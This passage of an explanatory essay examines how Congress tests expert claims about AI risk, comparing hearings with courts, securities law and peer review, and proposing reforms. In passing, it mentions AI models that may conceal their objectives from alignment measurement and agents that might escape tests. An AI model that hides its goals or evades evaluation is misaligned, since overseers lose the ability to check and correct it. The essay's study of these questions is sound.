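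Some of the witnesses also had products to sell. Apollo Research offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, and Hobbhahn recommended that Congress require AI companies to monitor their models and give outside evaluators access. Dragos sells security to industrial companies, and Gaudette said that many small utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly. Their advice may well be right, but a senator should allow for these interests as she would for OpenAI's.

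Nobody on the panel thought the warnings were exaggerated. Gaudette, the most restrained, said AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, but not necessarily creating new ones. His example was an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

A company's presence does not guarantee an answer either. On 5 October, former insiders warned the New York City Council about losing control of AI. Gioino reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was. Senators would have learned most from a panel with both Altman and Painter. Painter could have challenged Altman's account of the incident, and Altman could have supplied information METR had not seen.

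### Closed forums and private meetings

Congress also hears claims about AI outside hearings. From September to December 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three other senators held nine AI Insight Forums for companies, academics, unions and campaign groups. The public and the press could not attend. Hawley criticised the first forum for letting the heads of the largest technology companies advise senators in private.

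The forums lacked most of the checks of a hearing. Participants took no oath, and there was no public transcript. At the first forum, senators submitted written questions instead of questioning the guests directly. Schumer told reporters afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. Without a transcript, the public had to rely on his and other participants' accounts of what the show of hands meant.

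The forums left a partial record because the organisers published participants' written statements. These include Rocco Casagrande's statement about biological risks, from the forum on catastrophic risk that December. The guests at that forum included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who finds it hard to see how AI could cause human extinction. His presence made the closed forum better balanced than the public hearing in July 2023, where all three witnesses warned of severe danger. But only the people in the room could hear him and Bengio answer each other.

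A private meeting may leave no public record. In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Warner's spokesperson would not give the agenda. Companies must report how much they spend on lobbying and, in general terms, what they lobby about, but not what an executive told a senator.

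People who warn of catastrophe use private channels too. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Sanders planned a closed briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and METR's Cotra. OpenAI could not have disputed a mistake made there, just as METR could not dispute one made in Warner's office.

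Private briefings can be useful. Dario Amodei offered senators one on biological risks because the details could help an attacker, and people may admit doubts in private that they would not voice on camera. But lying in private carries less legal risk, because there is no oath and a conversation in one senator's office would rarely count as an "investigation or review" under the false-statements statute. A private claim can also influence a vote without anyone outside the room knowing about it.

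### What current and former staff can tell Congress

When executives decline to testify, employees may be the only other people who know what happened. Many have signed confidentiality agreements, and some have signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism even when it reveals no secrets. In May 2024, Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and OpenAI released most former staff from the agreements.

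That release made it easier for former employees to give opinions and forecasts, but it did not free them to disclose trade secrets. As a result, a former employee can safely tell a committee that a company is reckless but may hesitate to hand over the test results that would prove or disprove that claim. Kokotajlo told senators that he had resigned partly to "speak more freely", yet his most serious allegations about OpenAI concerned events after he left.

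Committees sometimes issue a "friendly" subpoena to a person who wants to talk but fears a lawsuit, because a private contract does not excuse anyone from obeying a valid subpoena. An employee who volunteers the same information without a subpoena has less protection.

Federal whistleblower law covers only part of what an AI employee might want to report:

- The Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who tell a member or committee of Congress about suspected fraud against shareholders. It does not protect a general warning that a product is dangerous.
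- The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Building a dangerous model may not violate any.
- Federal employees have a separate right to give information to Congress, which does not extend to the staff of private companies.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The law does not name Congress, and it is written for staff who work on the most serious safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company might not qualify. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, to protect a wider group of AI workers.

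Anyone can use the whistleblower page on the Senate Homeland Security Committee's website. Committee staff can keep a source's name private and ask a company for the documents the source describes. This would be a good way to check a claim such as Kokotajlo's about other swarms, because an employee would only need to say which records exist. If the company refused to hand over the records, the committee would still need the votes for a subpoena.

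## How courts, securities law and peer review test expert claims

A witness can tell a committee, "There is a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade," without explaining where the number came from. A witness under oath has to believe the claim, and the committee has to consider it relevant. An Anthropic employee made a similar claim in September 2026, putting the odds of extinction above 10 percent, and Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers preparing the company's share sale would handle such a risk. Federal courts, securities law and scientific journals would require more of the speaker than Congress does, though none of them could show that 10 percent is correct.

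### Expert witnesses in federal court

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions for expert testimony in federal trials. The expert needs relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Whoever calls the expert must also show the judge that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
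- reliable principles and methods produced it;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The "more likely than not" standard applies to these conditions, not to the danger itself, so an expert could testify to a risk of 10 percent, or 0.1 percent, if the method behind the figure was sound.

The Supreme Court explained how to assess an expert's method in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. A judge can consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and how widely scientists accept it. The list is flexible, and the judge is supposed to examine the method, not the conclusion.

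A witness offering the 10 percent figure would struggle with most of these factors, and so would one offering a figure of zero. Nobody can measure how often a method for predicting human extinction is wrong. A good record on other forecasts would help a little, but skilled forecasters badly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the 2025 virus-building trial. If either figure came from intuition, a judge would probably exclude it, though the expert might still be allowed to describe test results.

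Judges have not always been this strict, and many left the jury to weigh a weak factual basis, according to *Amended Rule 702 in 2025* (Mickus, 2025). An amendment in December 2023 wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule to correct this. By early 2026, arguably ten of the federal appeals courts were following it, according to *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26* (Mickus, Gray and colleagues, 2026). Mickus is a defence lawyer who campaigns for strict enforcement, so his count may be too high. The test also depends on an opposing party, because judges don't have to rule on reliability if nobody objects.

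Opposing lawyers get far more time to question an expert than a senator does. Before a civil trial, a hired expert normally has to file a report giving every opinion, the reasons and data behind it, and the expert's fee. The other side's lawyers can then question the expert for up to seven hours before trial, and again in front of the jury. They could ask what figure the expert gave last year, what has changed since, and what evidence would lower the figure to 5 percent.

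Congress could adopt the courts' use of expert reports and long questioning, but it would be a mistake to adopt their power to exclude expert testimony. Courts usually decide what has already happened between particular parties, while legislators sometimes have to act on a danger before anyone can calculate an error rate. A committee that applied *Daubert* strictly would hear almost nothing about new technologies.

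### Opinions in a share offering

A company that sells shares to the public must first file a registration statement describing its business and the risks of investing. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement misstates a material fact or leaves out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

The leading case on opinions in these filings is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. The Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue fact by turning out to be wrong. An opinion can still create liability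 in three ways:

1. The speaker does not hold it.
2. It contains a false supporting fact.
3. The filing leaves out facts about how the speaker formed the opinion, and a reasonable investor would be misled.

A witness could commit perjury in either of the first two ways if the lie was deliberate. Liability for a misleading omission goes further than perjury because it can apply even when the speaker is sincere. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer. But it doesn't have to reveal every doubt. In the Court's example, a company didn't have to mention one junior lawyer's concerns when six senior colleagues had approved the practice.

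Precise wording increases the risk of misleading listeners. The U.S. Supreme Court compared an executive's stated belief that the company has 1.3 million TVs in its warehouse with a stated belief that it has enough to meet demand. A reasonable listener would assume that the specific number rested on a more careful investigation. "10 percent within a decade" likewise implies more work than "a serious risk". A company that printed the figure would need to explain its basis or make clear how tentative it was, perhaps by calling it the chief executive's personal guess.

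Section 11 has applied to the statements about AI risk in Anthropic's share registration since 18 November 2026, when regulators declared it effective and the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). In the filing, which became public on 26 October, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" as they get better at concealing their objectives. *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a further warning that the models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

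Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. A securities filing that plainly warned of existential risk could probably omit that range without misleading investors, especially since he has given it publicly. It would be much easier to challenge a filing as misleading if it called the danger remote.

Investors who sue after shares fall rarely complain that a company overstated its risks, so lawyers have good reason to add warnings and little reason to remove them. Anthropic's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The warning about humanity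 is therefore weak evidence that the danger is large. A reassurance in the same document would deserve a little more attention, because investors could sue if it proved false.

Warnings can also mislead. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company over risk disclosures that described a privacy failure as hypothetical after staff had discovered one. An AI company would be open to the same claim if it warned that its agents "could" escape a test when it knew they already had and had not told investors.

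Section 11 of the Securities Act does not cover congressional testimony. But investors in a listed company can sue for fraud over its executives' public statements, which could include testimony, if they can prove intent or recklessness. Anthropic's executives now have a reason to be careful that they did not have in 2023.

### What referees check

A scientific journal usually sends a paper to two or three referees, researchers in the same field who advise the editor. They check whether the methods suit the question, the statistics make sense, the paper addresses earlier work, and the results support the conclusions. They rarely repeat an experiment, inspect the raw data or look for fraud.

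Peer reviewers also miss many errors. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper. Even a result that looks sound may not recur when the study is repeated. When a large team repeated 100 published psychology studies in 2015, 36 percent of the repeats produced a statistically significant result, compared with 97 percent of the originals.

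Referees would ask for the source of the 10 percent sentence, and the answer might show that the figure describes researchers' opinions rather than the risk itself. Katja Grace and colleagues, for example, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A referee can check how Grace and colleagues chose their sample and how many people replied. The result is then a well-supported claim about what researchers think. A witness can easily turn it into a claim about what AI will do, which the survey supports poorly even after publication.

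| Setting | What the speaker has to supply | Who looks for weaknesses | What happens to a sincere guess of 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | A sincere belief, usually with a written statement | Members, in short turns; other witnesses | It goes into the hearing record |
| Federal court | Data, a reliable method and an opinion that stays within both | The other side's lawyers and experts | The judge probably excludes it if the other side objects |
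| Share offering | A sincere belief, true supporting facts and no misleading silence about its basis | The company's lawyers beforehand; investors afterwards | Buyers may sue if the wording implied research that nobody did |
| Scientific journal | A method and sources that other researchers can assess | Referees and an editor | The editor asks for a basis or rejects the paper |

### Whom committees choose to hear

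Political scientists have studied Congress's choice of witnesses in more detail than members' use of the testimony. In the largest study, *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You collected records of 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018 and sorted the witnesses into 18 types by employer. Federal officials made up about 25 percent, corporations 9 percent, and think tanks and universities together 8 percent. The number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak, so each witness now accounts for a larger share of the testimony Congress hears.

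Committees invite different people at different stages. Ban and colleagues analyzed House legislative hearings and found that committees heard relatively more from officials, researchers and corporations when no bill was attached to the hearing. When a specific bill was under discussion, they turned to unions, trade associations and membership groups, which could tell them who would support it. The July 2023 hearing looks like the first, exploratory kind, since two of its three witnesses were professors and senators were still preparing to legislate.

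Party interests also affect which witnesses committees call. When the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, the share of officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points. The share from think tanks and universities rose by two points, more than a fifth of its usual level. Ban, Park and You (2025) later summarized their research in *How Congress Gathers Information*, writing that legislators "strategically choose" witnesses who suit their goals. A committee that hears many professors may therefore be seeking expertise or avoiding the president's experts.

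The researchers also measured how analytical the testimony was, meaning how much of it made policy claims that evidence could contradict. They counted words associated with reasoning and information in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Among witnesses, officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. In an average testimony of 1,923 words, officials used about 32 more of them than private citizens did.

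That gap is small, and the method measures vocabulary, so it would give the 10 percent sentence the same score whether a team had spent a year on the estimate or the witness had made it up. These results also don't show how often testimony changes a member's mind. They do show that committees have some control over how much analysis they hear, which is a reason to take reform seriously.

### Swearing in every witness

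Requiring every witness to testify under oath would address only deliberate lies, such as telling senators that a risk is 10 percent while privately believing it is 1 percent. The requirement would make the most difference at legislative hearings, where the false-statements statute may not apply.

If every witness had to testify under oath, an engineer who only half-remembers an alarming test might decline to appear for fear of a perjury investigation. The Justice Department could also investigate a witness whom the administration dislikes, and the witness would have to pay legal fees even if acquitted. But the requirement would prevent a chair from swearing in only the witnesses he distrusts. It is worth adopting because an oath takes only a minute, though it would rarely improve a forecast.

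### Disclosing private funding and shares

The House disclosure form for witnesses doesn't cover private funding or shareholdings, and the Senate has no general form. A broader disclosure rule would help members notice when a supposedly independent witness stands to gain from putting AI risk at 10 percent, or shares a donor with others who give that estimate.

Disclosure could expose donors to an unpopular cause to harassment and lead them to stop giving. Small groups that raise early warnings often rely on a few donors, so they would suffer most. The Supreme Court took this problem seriously in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), when it struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state. A hostile committee chair could also spend a witness's whole appearance on who paid for the research instead of its content.

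A narrow rule would avoid much of this. Witnesses could name only funders that supply more than, for example, a tenth of their organisation's budget, and report the value of their shares in broad ranges, as members of Congress do for their own assets.

### Labelling evidence and confidence

Committees could ask witnesses to mark each main claim as an observed result, an extrapolation, a personal probability or a recommendation, and to say how confident they are and why. This would help readers distinguish findings from guesses that sound like findings. The label on the 10 percent sentence might be "personal probability; based on my own judgement and conversations with colleagues; low confidence".

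The federal courts considered something similar but decided against it. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the rules committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, describes his proposal to forbid experts from overstating their conclusions. He had found overstatement by forensic experts in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. The Justice Department opposed the ban, and groups representing both plaintiffs and defendants worried that it would interfere with experts' choice of words. Committee members feared arguments over every use of "definitely". The committee settled for the milder requirement that an opinion reflect a reliable application of the method.

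Capra also explains that experts overstate because a qualified opinion makes less impression, even when the qualification is correct. Confidence labels could therefore penalise honest witnesses. If a researcher wrote "low confidence" beside an early warning, a senator might read those two words aloud and ignore the rest.

Standard vocabulary can make this worse. US intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for probabilities between 5 and 20 percent. By that standard, a 10 percent chance of human extinction is "very unlikely", which sounds reassuring. Witnesses should give the number, if they have one, and describe the evidence separately.

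Someone other than the witness may also try to write the label. In 1989 the climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate subcommittee that the White House budget office had changed his written testimony to make his conclusions about global warming seem less certain. Labels would be safest if witnesses chose their own, and if a committee could question a label but not reject testimony because of it. Although weak, this rule would give every member an obvious question to ask.

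### Enforcing deadlines for written answers

A firm deadline for witnesses' answers would help when a company holds unpublished evidence about a claim, such as the success rate in Amodei's biology tests. The simplest way to enforce the deadline is to print any unanswered question with a note that the witness did not reply.

A deadline does not ensure useful answers, as Altman's identical replies to Durbin and Kennedy showed. Committees would also need someone to read the answers and send back the evasive ones.

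The burden would be very uneven. OpenAI can give 50 questions to its lawyers, while a former employee would have to answer them alone and might decide never to testify again. Members could use the questions against witnesses they dislike. In 2013 senators sent Gina McCarthy, the nominee to head the Environmental Protection Agency, more than 1,000 written questions. Capping the number of questions and giving more time to witnesses who have no organisation to help them would make the reform much fairer.

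### Giving Congress more technical staff

Expert staff could catch sincere but poorly supported claims by asking the witness to break the 10 percent into steps. Suppose she sees a 50 percent chance that someone builds AI able to overpower humanity within a decade, a 40 percent chance that such a system would try, and a 50 percent chance that nobody would stop it. Multiplying these gives 10 percent. If each estimate is twice as high as it should be, the correct answer is 1.25 percent, and errors compound in the same way if the estimates are all too low. Members could then argue about the steps, some of which have evidence behind them.

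Congress used to have an agency for this kind of work, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study new technologies for committees. A new Republican majority in the House led its closure in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had relied on the office most, with other House committees before and after the closure. Researchers made up 7.3 percent of witnesses before the closure. Afterward, their share at the two committees fell by at least 24 percent relative to that level.

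Committees that lost their own experts did not invite more from outside, probably because the office's staff had helped them find scientists and sort through competing opinions. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from two committees and the House cut committee staff at the same time.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has partly filled the gap with a science and technology team, set up in 2019, that writes technology assessments and advises committees. At a June 2026 hearing, Karen Donfried, who heads the Congressional Research Service, was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models" at producing analysis for members, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, though members might hope that AI could do some of this work more cheaply.

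Expert staff could also block early warnings. They help decide who is worth hearing, and the first person to notice a danger will often lack published evidence and the support of colleagues. Careful assessments can take more than a year, which is a long time in AI. Staff should therefore advise on how well a claim is supported but not be able to veto witnesses.

Politicians can also turn against the experts. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter doubted that space weapons could ever protect the American population from a nuclear attack. The general in charge of the missile defence programme demanded that the office withdraw it. The office asked outside experts to review the paper and, with their support, stood by it. Oversight by a board with equal numbers from each party gave the office some protection, but Congress still stopped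 funding it in 1995.

New staff would also need access to evidence. The Government Accountability Office has legal rights to federal agencies' records but generally not to those of private AI companies. To check a claim about an unreleased model, its experts would need the company to cooperate or a committee to issue a subpoena.
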